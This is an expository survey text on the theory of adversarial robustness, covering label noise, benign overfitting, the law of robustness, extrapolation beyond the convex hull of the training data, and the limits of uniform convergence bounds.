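Most of the results so far assume that the training labels are correct, but real datasets contain mistakes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that around 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. A large network can fit the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is in the training set with the label "cat". A model that fits this label exactly misclassifies the photograph, and usually nearby images of dogs too. If the target score is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the model's score at the photograph is −1, and it stays negative at every point within a distance of 1/L, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. The model therefore misclassifies every picture of a dog within that distance. Its score also has to change steeply wherever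 correctly labeled dogs lie close to mislabeled ones.

In high dimensions, a small ball around a mislabeled training point contains hardly any probability, so a model can fit thousands of wrong labels with almost no effect on its test error if the resulting errors stay inside such balls.

### Low test error despite wrong labels

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still have nearly optimal test error. One of their methods divides the space between the training inputs into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and interpolates the labels linearly inside each one. If one corner of a simplex has the wrong label 1 and the others have the correct label 0, the prediction is wrong only where the interpolated value exceeds one half. That region is a half-size copy of the simplex at the mislabeled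 corner, and in d dimensions it has 1/2^d of the simplex's volume. Copying the label of the nearest training example gets about 1/d of the simplex wrong. In 20 dimensions, that is about 5%, compared with about one part in a million for interpolation.

As the training set grows, the nearest-example rule can end up with almost twice the lowest possible test error. Under some conditions on the data, the test error of interpolation ends up exceeding the lowest possible error by a fraction that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Belkin and colleagues also studied a weighted average of the labels of nearby training examples, with weights that grow without limit as the input approaches an example. This method fits every label, and its test error approaches the lowest possible error in any number of dimensions.

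If every input has some chance of a wrong label, then with enough training examples the model has an error within any chosen distance of every point, even though the total probability of its errors tends to zero. The proof covers the space with small balls and uses enough examples for each ball to contain a wrongly labelled one. In high dimensions, that number is impractical. Placing a training example within 0.5 of every point of the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions takes more than 10⁹²⁴ examples.

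*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved a version for finite training sets. Suppose that balls of radius ρ cover the data, that the true labels within each ball agree, and that the balls have roughly equal probabilities. Once every ball contains a mislabelled training example, any model that fits the training set exactly has a robust error of 100% at size 2ρ, because two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart. With 100 balls and 1% of the labels wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough for every ball to contain a mislabelled one with 95% probability. The theorem applies to every type of model, even one that is wrong only at the mislabelled inputs and so has zero test error.

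The theorem is weaker in high dimensions because a ball must be large to hold a useful share of the data. If a class is a Gaussian cluster of radius ρ, two of its members are typically about 1.4ρ apart, so a perturbation of 2ρ is longer than the distance between them. In Huster and colleagues' measurements, most CIFAR-10 images are further from any differently labelled image than the size of the usual perturbation. A dog labelled "cat" counts as differently labelled from the other dogs, so wrong labels alone can't explain the errors that attacks find near most test images. Sanyal and colleagues agree that classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than wrong labels alone would make them.

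They tested the effect on a dataset made from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made each example by adding Gaussian noise to one of the images, and flipped some of the 4,000 training labels. When the noise was weak, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't fit the flipped labels, and both its test error and its robust error stayed low. When the noise had a variance of 1, the network fitted every label, and for a range of flip rates its test error stayed close to zero while its robust error rose steeply. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to flipped training examples. The network fitted the correct labels first and had far fewer adversarial examples at that stage, which may be one reason stopping training early improves robustness.

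Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The ordinary network fitted all the labels, while the adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were among the random ones. Random labelling would make about 8,100 labels wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit correctly labelled images that were unlike the rest of their class, which made them worse on similar test images.

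### The law of robustness

A function can fit wrong labels without being steep if the training inputs are far apart. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4 can fit any labels of ±1. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs a great many parameters to represent such a function.

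Their theorem uses squared error. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs. A model that predicted the average label at every input would have a mean squared error of σ². If a model's error on the training set is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where C hides constants and logarithms. The bound covers every function in the model class at once, so it holds for any training method. The theorem assumes that:

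- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a constant c. This holds for the uniform distribution on a unit sphere and for Gaussian inputs of length about 1. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, if there are few components relative to n.
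- The noise level σ² is above zero.
- The p parameters are bounded, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the model's output. The bounds enter only through a logarithm, so they may grow as a power of n and d.
- The dimension d is at least a constant times L²σ²/ε².

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072. The table leaves out the factor ε/σ, the constants and the logarithms. Its last column gives 1/L, the distance from a training input with a fitted label of ±1 within which the Lipschitz constant L guarantees the score's sign. These distances are for inputs of length about 1.

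| Parameters, p | Smallest Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 500,000 | 18 | 0.057 |
| 5 million | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 50 million | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

With as many parameters as training examples, the constant is √3,072, or about 55. A constant of 1 takes nd parameters, about 150 million.

These figures show how the requirement scales and are not guarantees. One version of the theorem with explicit constants has a factor of 10,000 under the square root, which divides the Lipschitz constant by 100, from 55 to 0.55. The factor ε/σ also lowers the requirement. For a model that fits every label exactly, ε = σ², so the factor is σ. If 1% of labels of ±1 are flipped, σ is about 0.2, and the number of parameters required for a given Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of 25.

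A Lipschitz constant of 1 is also much stricter than the usual perturbations require. If CIFAR-10 pixel values typically differ from their averages by 0.25, a typical image is about 14 from the average image. The usual perturbations have an L2 length of up to 1.74, which is about an eighth of that distance. A constant of 8 is enough to guarantee the sign of the output over an eighth of the input's length. Under the law, that constant requires about 2.4 million parameters instead of 150 million.

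### Why the law holds

The argument is simplest when the labels are random, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model must fit them exactly.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, it takes that more distant value with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). With d = 3,072, L = 10 and c = 1, this is less than one in two million. About half of the training examples have that label, so the function fits the whole training set with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent.
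2. A set of N such functions contains one that fits with probability at most N times as high, exp(log N − nd/L²). This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L², or equivalently unless L is at least about √(nd/log N).
3. A model with p adjustable parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding its parameters to a fine grid hardly changes its output. With 1,000 possible values per parameter, the grid has N = 1,000^p functions, and log N is 6.9p. Replacing log N by p gives √(nd/p), up to a logarithm.

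The full theorem allows labels that are only partly random. Write each label as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label at x and z is the noise. The training error is then

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − (2/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))

The first term on the right is close to σ², the next can't be negative, and the noise is uncorrelated with g. An error of σ² − ε therefore requires the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) to be at least about ε/2, so the model's outputs have to correlate with the noise. A function chosen in advance can do this only by chance. Isoperimetry keeps its values within about L/√d of their mean, so the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) is typically around σL/√(nd). The probability that it reaches ε is about exp(−ε²nd/(σ²L²)), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

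The theorem requires noisy labels, because without noise the target could be a smooth function that a small model represents exactly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the theorem also does not apply if training stops once the model's error has fallen to the noise level.

The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant also requires bounded parameters, because a single real number of unlimited size can index an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can fit at least three quarters of random labels on up to 2^d/100 points. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5, regardless of the number of points.

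Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law either. If only s of a network's p parameters are non-zero, s times a logarithm of p replaces p in the bound. A weight that a convolutional network uses at many positions counts as one parameter. For deep networks, the bound weakens by a factor of the square root of the number of layers, but this weakening nearly disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate.

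### A smooth model that memorises everything

About nd parameters are also enough. A model can have a bump over each training input that equals the label at that input and falls to zero at a distance of one half. Random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so the bumps don't overlap. The model therefore fits every label, right or wrong, with a Lipschitz constant of 2. It stores the d coordinates and the label of each of the n examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

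Smaller models can use the same idea if they first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions. With 48 dimensions instead of 3,072, distances shrink by a factor of about 8, so the bumps must be about 8 times as steep. The number of parameters falls to about 2.4 million, as the law predicts for that steepness. The method works if the number of remaining dimensions is at least a constant multiple of log n, and it matches the law over almost the whole range from n to nd parameters.

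The bump model gives a score of zero to nearly every fresh input, because fresh inputs on the sphere almost always fall outside every bump. It is large and smooth and fits its training set perfectly, but it has learned nothing about other inputs. Under the law, a model must be large to fit noisy labels smoothly, but being large and smooth does not guarantee a low test error or a low robust error.

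### Forecasts for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. In those experiments, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 directions. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is about 1 to 10 million, which is closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

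The comparison is inexact. Bubeck and Sellke chose the effective dimension loosely and treated the few per cent of hard images as label noise. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under L-infinity attacks, whereas the law relates training error to an L2 Lipschitz constant. Rough agreement is weak evidence because the effective dimension has a tenfold range.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images with 200,000 coordinates each and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller. From these figures, they predicted that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. In 2021, robustly trained ImageNet networks had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were still too small.

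The forecast depends heavily on the effective dimension and the number of images. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would make nd about 560 million, within the range of the 2021 networks. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes has only a little over a million images, which would lower the forecast about tenfold.

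A robust ImageNet model with fewer than 10 billion parameters would count against the forecast, but it wouldn't refute the theorem. The model might not fit its training labels below the noise level, or it might resist only perturbations so small that a Lipschitz constant well above 1 is enough. A very large model that failed under attack wouldn't refute the theorem either, because the theorem sets only a minimum size for robustness. A proper test would need data with a known distribution and noise level, and networks whose training error on those data has been measured.

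### Other distributions and other measures of robustness

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption of isoperimetry. For any distribution on a ball of radius 1, they proved that fitting below the noise level requires

Lip(f) ≥ C · ε · √(n/p)

The dimension d drops out of the bound because functions on an arbitrary distribution need not concentrate around their means. If half of the inputs are at one point and half at another, a function with a small Lipschitz constant can take quite different values on the two halves. Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for smooth fitting. The stronger bound √(nd/p) still applies to isoperimetric data, so about n parameters can be enough only for other data, such as inputs that vary in few directions.

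Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any number of parameters, Lip(f) ≥ C · ε · n^(1/d). More examples in the same space lie closer together, so a function that fits their noise must be steeper. They call this effect a curse of big data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 with d = 3,072 and about 3 with an effective dimension of 10. The proven constant C is so small that the bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 until n exceeds 768^d, so the theorem doesn't show that more data reduce robustness at the size of real training sets.

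More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to the gap between robust error on the training set and on fresh inputs, which Bubeck and Sellke had called a fantastic open problem. Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of σ² − ε. An attacker who can move each training input by a distance r changes the score by at most Lr, so the robust training error is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)². The robust error on fresh inputs is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The difference between the two is therefore at least

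σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)²

When σ² = 0.25 and Lr = 0.1, a model that fits its labels exactly has a robust error of at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.25 on fresh inputs. Smoothness keeps the robust training error low but can't reduce the noise in fresh labels.

More and colleagues then bounded how large the gap can be for functions with a given Lipschitz constant. For all such functions, they report a minimum constant of order n^(1/d), the same order as Wu and colleagues' bound. For the subset with low robust error, their bound depends on r, but its order is never higher than that of the n^(1/d) bound, which already applies to those functions. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and the paper has no experiments.

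The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers. Multiplying a model's score by 10 makes the constant 10 times as large without changing any of its answers. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, used the mean distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Their law covers a finite set of classifiers on isoperimetric inputs. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the number of parameters, and assume that p is at least n. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest test error that any classifier in the set can reach, then in high dimensions its mean distance is at most of order

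(1/ε) · √(p/(nd))

A mean distance of order 1 therefore requires p to be of order nd. The proof can apply isoperimetry to the signed distance to the boundary because this function has Lipschitz constant 1, even though the classifier's output is discontinuous.

This adds little when the inputs come from a single sphere. If a classifier gives each label half of a unit sphere, isoperimetry alone limits the mean distance to 0.8/√d, however many parameters the model has. In 3,072 dimensions, that limit is 0.014. The law can be more informative for mixtures, where the classes may occupy separate regions, and von Berg and colleagues state that their proof extends to mixtures.

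They also proved a version for infinite sets of classifiers, which uses the score's average size divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio doesn't change when the score is rescaled, and it is never larger than the mean distance to the boundary. They needed the ratio because a classifier can be very sensitive to its parameters even when its boundary is distant. For example, the sign of w · tanh(x) reverses for almost every x when w changes from slightly above zero to slightly below.

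The experiments used fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance to the boundary and the ratio both increased with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. Measures based on the size of the weights didn't follow test accuracy. The distance also grew in convolutional networks and in networks whose neurons are either on or off.

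This trend is consistent with the law, but it doesn't test whether nd parameters are needed. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 had about 36 million parameters, roughly a quarter of nd, and the fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%. The law also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so it doesn't predict that a particular network will come close to that limit. Wider networks may have been more robust for other reasons, such as the solutions that gradient descent finds at each width.

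### When more parameters do not help

Whether a large model comes near the limit depends on its type. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studied two types. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose incoming weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts the outgoing weights. A neural tangent kernel model is a linear approximation of a network around its initial weights, and describes very wide networks in lazy training. According to von Berg and colleagues' summary of the results, enough parameters make the neural tangent kernel model smooth, but not the random-feature model.

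More parameters can increase robust error. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the robust error of random-feature models after adversarial training, in the limit where n, d and p grow in proportion. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is a linear function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1, plus noise of variance τ². Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the formula.

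When the attacker can barely perturb the inputs, the error peaks where the number of parameters p equals the number of training examples n, then falls, and is lowest for infinitely many parameters. This pattern is known as double descent. With L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 and no label noise, however, the best model has a finite number of parameters, somewhat above n, and larger models do worse. With perturbations of 0.1 and 100 or more training examples per input coordinate, the robust error rises over the whole range of model sizes in at least one of the plotted settings.

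For perturbations of length 1 or more, a trained model of any size does worse than one that always predicts zero, whose squared error is 1 + τ². The task explains much of this result, which Hassani and Javanmard find somewhat surprising. A perturbation of length 1 can change the true linear function's output by 1, and the error compares the model's output with the original label, so even the true function has a robust error of at least 1 + τ². The results for smaller perturbations are better evidence that extra parameters do harm, because there the true function does much better than a constant prediction.

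These results don't contradict the law, which applies only to models that fit their training labels below the noise level. A small model can be smooth because it doesn't fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard make the same point and add that a robust model may have to give up accuracy on the training inputs to do well in the balls around them.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, showed that fitting adversarial training data need not be harmful. They assume well-separated classes, small perturbations, relatively high-quality data and a sufficiently smooth target function. Under these conditions, some networks with only slightly more than n parameters have an arbitrarily small robust error on the training set and a low robust error on fresh inputs. This is far fewer than nd parameters, but the result bounds robust error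 on such data and doesn't require a small Lipschitz constant everywhere. The proof constructs the networks and doesn't show that training would find them. The smoothness condition matters because, according to earlier work they cite, a guarantee for every well-separated distribution requires a number of parameters exponential in d.

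## What errors beside the training data mean for theories of generalisation

Trained models are often right on fresh inputs far from every training example and wrong on inputs that differ very slightly from one. Each of these facts counts against a popular explanation of why models that fit their training set also do well on fresh inputs. Accuracy far from the data is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mainly fill the gaps between training examples. Uniform convergence, the method behind many mathematical guarantees of generalisation, can fail because of errors close to the data.

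### New inputs outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The hull of three points in a plane, for example, is a triangle. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it lies outside. Many papers also use "interpolation" in a different sense, to mean fitting the training data exactly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie inside the hull.

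They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988). As the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of n others tends to zero if n is below

2^(d/2) / d

This is about 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions and 10⁴⁵⁹ in 3,072.

As Balestriero and colleagues state the theorem, the probability also tends to 1 above this threshold, but that actually requires far more training points. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of the points are more than 0.993 from the centre. If a new point is that far out, a flat cut through it, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices off a cap with less than 10⁻⁹³ of the ball's volume. The new point is outside the hull if this cap contains no training points, and even 10⁹⁰ training points would almost always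 leave the cap empty. The stated threshold is roughly the sample size at which one of the n points first falls inside the hull of the others.

New points may not be weighted averages of the training points even when the data vary in only a few ways. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, the number of samples needed for new points to be weighted averages of them depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contained the data. As the surrounding space grew, this number stayed the same for Gaussian data in a four-dimensional flat subspace but rose for data on a curve that bent through every dimension.

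They then tested MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using up to 147 pixel values from a central patch or a shrunken copy of each image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training set fell exponentially as the number of values grew. They found the same pattern in the 512 features that ResNet18, an 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet, computes from each image. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull when only a few randomly chosen features are used.

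| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An image outside the training set's convex hull on 30 features is also outside it on all 512, because a weighted average of the training images' features that matched the image on all 512 would also match it on those 30. The network's features therefore don't turn the task into interpolation.

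Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far outside the hull the test images are, using an optimiser to find the weighted average of training images closest to each one. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 13.7 from the hull. That is 26% of the largest distance between two training images, and less than the average distance of 19. The nearest point of the hull was typically a mixture of only a few training images (26 in one case), and moving a test image there visibly changed the object in it.

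### Whether hull membership matters

The convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how hard an input is. Suppose a model is trained on a million points spaced evenly around a circle. A new point on the circle is extremely close to two of them, but it counts as extrapolation because it is outside the hull. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, although it is far from every training point.

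Small perturbations show that a network's errors don't simply increase with distance from the convex hull of the training data. An attack that changes each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the attacked image is within that distance of the hull. An ordinary network often misclassifies such an image, yet it correctly classifies most test images, all of which are outside the hull and some of which are many times further from it.

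Balestriero and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Nearly all new inputs are outside the hull, so a model's behaviour inside the hull is weak evidence of its accuracy on those inputs. They reject hull membership as an indicator of generalisation and call for a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

Yousefzadeh keeps the definition but distinguishes moderate extrapolation, to new images of the kinds the model has learned, from extrapolation to unrelated tasks, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours. On this view, generalisation depends on how the decision boundary continues outside the hull. In a two-dimensional example, a polynomial of degree 7 separates two classes. Changing the curve outside the hull while keeping its shape inside requires a higher degree, and therefore more parameters. Many such curves fit the training data equally well, so the training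 method determines which one the model learns. The example shows why fitting the training data doesn't determine a model's outputs outside the hull, but a curve in the plane is weak evidence about what determines them in large networks.

### A guarantee for every model at once

If we choose a model before seeing any data, its error on n random examples is probably close to its test error. This argument fails for a trained model, because training chose it to fit those same examples. Uniform convergence gets round the problem by covering every model that training might choose. Write err(h) for the test error of a model h and err_S(h) for its error on a dataset S. The guarantee for a set of models H is

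P[ |err(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over random datasets S of size n, and δ is a small allowance for unlucky ones. The trained model's test error is then at most its training error plus ε, whichever model in H training picked.

For a finite set of N models, a standard calculation gives ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). If each of p parameters takes one of 1,000 values, as in the proof of the law of robustness, then N = 1000^p and ε exceeds 1 once p is more than about 0.3n. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out for overparameterised networks. Later work therefore restricted H to models that training is likely to produce, such as those whose weights stay small or close to their initial values.

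Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested some of these refined bounds on MNIST. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer, using one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of about 4.8, because the weights moved further during training. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell, though more slowly than the test error.

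These results concern particular bounds, and a better choice of H might give a tighter one. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest useful H. They discard a share δ of all possible datasets and let H contain only the models that training produces on the rest. Their simplest example shows why even this can fail. Inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the learned model matches the true rule except at the mirror image −x of each training input x, where it is wrong. Its test error is zero because a fresh input practically never hits one of those points. But the mirrored dataset is exactly as likely as the original, and the model gets all of it wrong, so a guarantee that covers both datasets must allow a gap of 1 between test error and error on the dataset.

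### Moving every training point to the other sphere

That learner is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a trained network. They used two concentric spheres, as Gilmer and colleagues had, but in 1,000 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.1. Their network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, and they trained it on 4,096 to 65,536 points, until it classified 99% of them by a wide margin. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training points.

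They then built a second dataset, S′, by moving each point in the training set S straight outward or inward to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and changing its label to match. The network misclassified every point of S′, even with about 60,000 training points. In two-dimensional slices through pairs of training points, the decision boundary bent so far around these points that the nearest point on the other sphere was on the wrong side. In a slice through two new points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

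These errors differ from those that attacks usually look for. Moving a point to the other sphere changes its true label, but the network's answer stays the same. This counts as an error only under the error-region definition. The corrupted-instance definition keeps the original label, so the network looks robust to these moves.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains why the earlier spheres experiment doesn't imply this result. Gilmer and colleagues found errors near fresh points, in whatever direction their search led. Showing that uniform convergence fails requires a whole dataset of errors, built from the training set, that is as likely to be drawn as a fresh training set. The dataset S′ meets this condition because the points are spread evenly over both spheres.

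The rest of the argument holds for any method of training. Suppose the guarantee covers all but a share δ of datasets. Draw a training set S at random, and let h be the model trained on it. Four things could go wrong:

- The guarantee doesn't cover S. This has probability at most δ.
- The guarantee doesn't cover S′. This also has probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The test error of h is above some small value η. For a method that generalises well, this has probability at most δ.
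- The model h gets part of S′ right. Assume that this too has probability at most δ.

If δ is below one quarter, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some S none of the four happens. The guarantee must then cover h on S′, where its error is 1 although its test error is at most η. Hence

ε ≥ |err(h) − err_S′(h)| ≥ 1 − η

and the better the model generalises, the emptier the guarantee becomes. Discarding unlucky datasets doesn't help, because the discarded share must be the same for all models, while each model has its own bad dataset. For the spheres, the last assumption rests on experiment and not on proof.

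The argument applies to two-sided guarantees, which limit the gap in both directions. The model's error on S′ is higher than its test error, which is harmless in practice. A purely one-sided guarantee could ignore it, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing methods bound both directions. They also examined PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over random variations of a model and are usually stated as one-sided. In the linear example below, the standard ways of converting such a bound into one for a single model give a bound of at least about 0.22, however small the test error.

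### The linear example

A linear classifier allows a full proof. Each input has two parts. The first, x₁, equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second, x₂, is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

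w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ

For every input, the signal part adds y · w₁·x₁ = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the score multiplied by the true label. The noise part adds more if the input was in the training set, because the sum w₂ then contains that input's own noise, which adds ‖x₂‖² ≈ 32. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1 when D = 1,000n.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Score times label |
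|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Fresh input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

Each total varies by about 1, so the classifier is right on practically all training examples and wrong on only about 4 in 100,000 fresh inputs. But it is wrong on every training example once the sign of the example's noise is reversed. Reversing the sign of Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original, and the guarantee fails as before.

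Each reversed input is 11.3 from its original, further than the typical distance of 8 between the noise parts of two unrelated examples. The classifier also has errors much closer to the data. With n = 1,000, moving the noise part directly against w₂ causes an error after a distance of 0.20 for a training example and only 0.022 for a fresh input. But the proof doesn't use these closer errors. Uniform convergence fails because some of the model's errors form a plausible dataset. In the spheres example, that dataset happens to lie close to the training data.

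Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large deep networks in general have a similar structure. One part of the learned function would be simple and would determine the answer on most fresh inputs. The other part would come from accidental features of the training set and would affect the answer only in regions with very little probability. They don't construct a bad dataset for photographs.

### When the effect on the spheres disappears

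Nagarajan and Kolter report that the effect depends on how close the spheres are. When the outer sphere has radius 2 instead of 1.1, the network classifies both the test data and S′ perfectly. The effect also weakens if the training set is too large for the network's width. In what they call a very informal argument, they suggest that the boundary may still have small bends when the spheres are far apart. The problem would then recur for two other spheres that fit inside those bends, so a guarantee that had to hold for many distributions would still fail.

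*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* gives a mathematical account for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained on squared error. It traces the effect to the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds to the score. If x is at radius r and x̃ is the point in the same direction at radius r̃, then

f(x̃) = (r̃/r) · f(x) + c · (1 − r̃/r)

where c depends on the training set and the output bias but not on x. With no output bias, c is 0 and rescaling an input only rescales its score. Both spheres then get the same label in every direction, so the network is right exactly half of the time when the classes are equally common.

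If the network has an output bias c, its errors on S′ depend on the size of c. In an example where the inner sphere has radius 1 and label +1, and the outer sphere has radius 1.11 and label −1, an inner training point has a score of 1. The point above it on the outer sphere then has a score of 1.11 − 0.11c, which is correctly negative only if c is above about 10.1. For an outer training point, the corresponding threshold is about 9.1. The network therefore gets all of S′ wrong when c is below 9.1 and all of it right when c is above 10.1.

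The model can classify fresh points correctly even when it misclassifies S′, because training forces scores of exactly ±1 only at the training points. Suppose c is 9 and the score in some fresh direction is 0.45 on the inner sphere. The formula gives −0.49 on the outer sphere, so both points are classified correctly. In the direction of an inner training point, the score on the outer sphere is 0.12, which is wrong because it should be negative.

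In general, the two thresholds are r₁/(r₂ − r₁) and r₂/(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the inner and outer radii. For radii of 1 and 1.1 they are 10 and 11, but for radii of 1 and 2 they are only 1 and 2. The lower thresholds fit the finding that the effect vanishes when the outer radius is 2, although c also changes with the radii. More training data raises c, and in an averaged version of the model c eventually passes both thresholds. The remedy in the paper's title is a larger output bias, which raises c without extra data. It also worked in experiments on an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

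The paper also tested the conjecture about a simple part and an accidental part. It split the infinitely wide network into its natural mathematical components and kept only the most important one. That component classified the training and test data perfectly but got S′ wrong when the training set was small. The paper concludes that the effect comes from data in which only the radius matters and doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. The remedy, however, applies only to the spheres and doesn't affect the linear example.

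### Bounding a simpler model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the learned model and apply it to a simpler surrogate. For any surrogate q,

err(h) − err_S(h) = [err(h) − err(q)] + [err(q) − err_S(q)] + [err_S(q) − err_S(h)]

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle bracket. The surrogate may fit the training data worse than h does, which makes the last bracket larger, but in return it can belong to a set of models with a small uniform gap.

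Negrea and colleagues' main example is linear regression with more features than training examples. Each label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly, so its training error is zero. No predictor can have a test error below σ², and under a known condition on the inputs, the learner's test error approaches that minimum as the number of training examples, n, grows. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in few directions compared with n, and weakly in far more than n directions. But Negrea and colleagues prove that no set containing the learned predictor with probability above two thirds can have a uniform gap as low as 1.5σ² as n grows.

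The surrogate comes from the same inputs and the same learner, but with the noise removed from the labels. The three brackets are then easy to interpret:

- The last bracket is the average squared noise on the training set, about σ², because the surrogate predicts the noise-free labels exactly.
- The middle bracket tends to zero by uniform convergence.
- The first bracket is the extra test error from having fitted the noise, which tends to zero under the same condition on the inputs.

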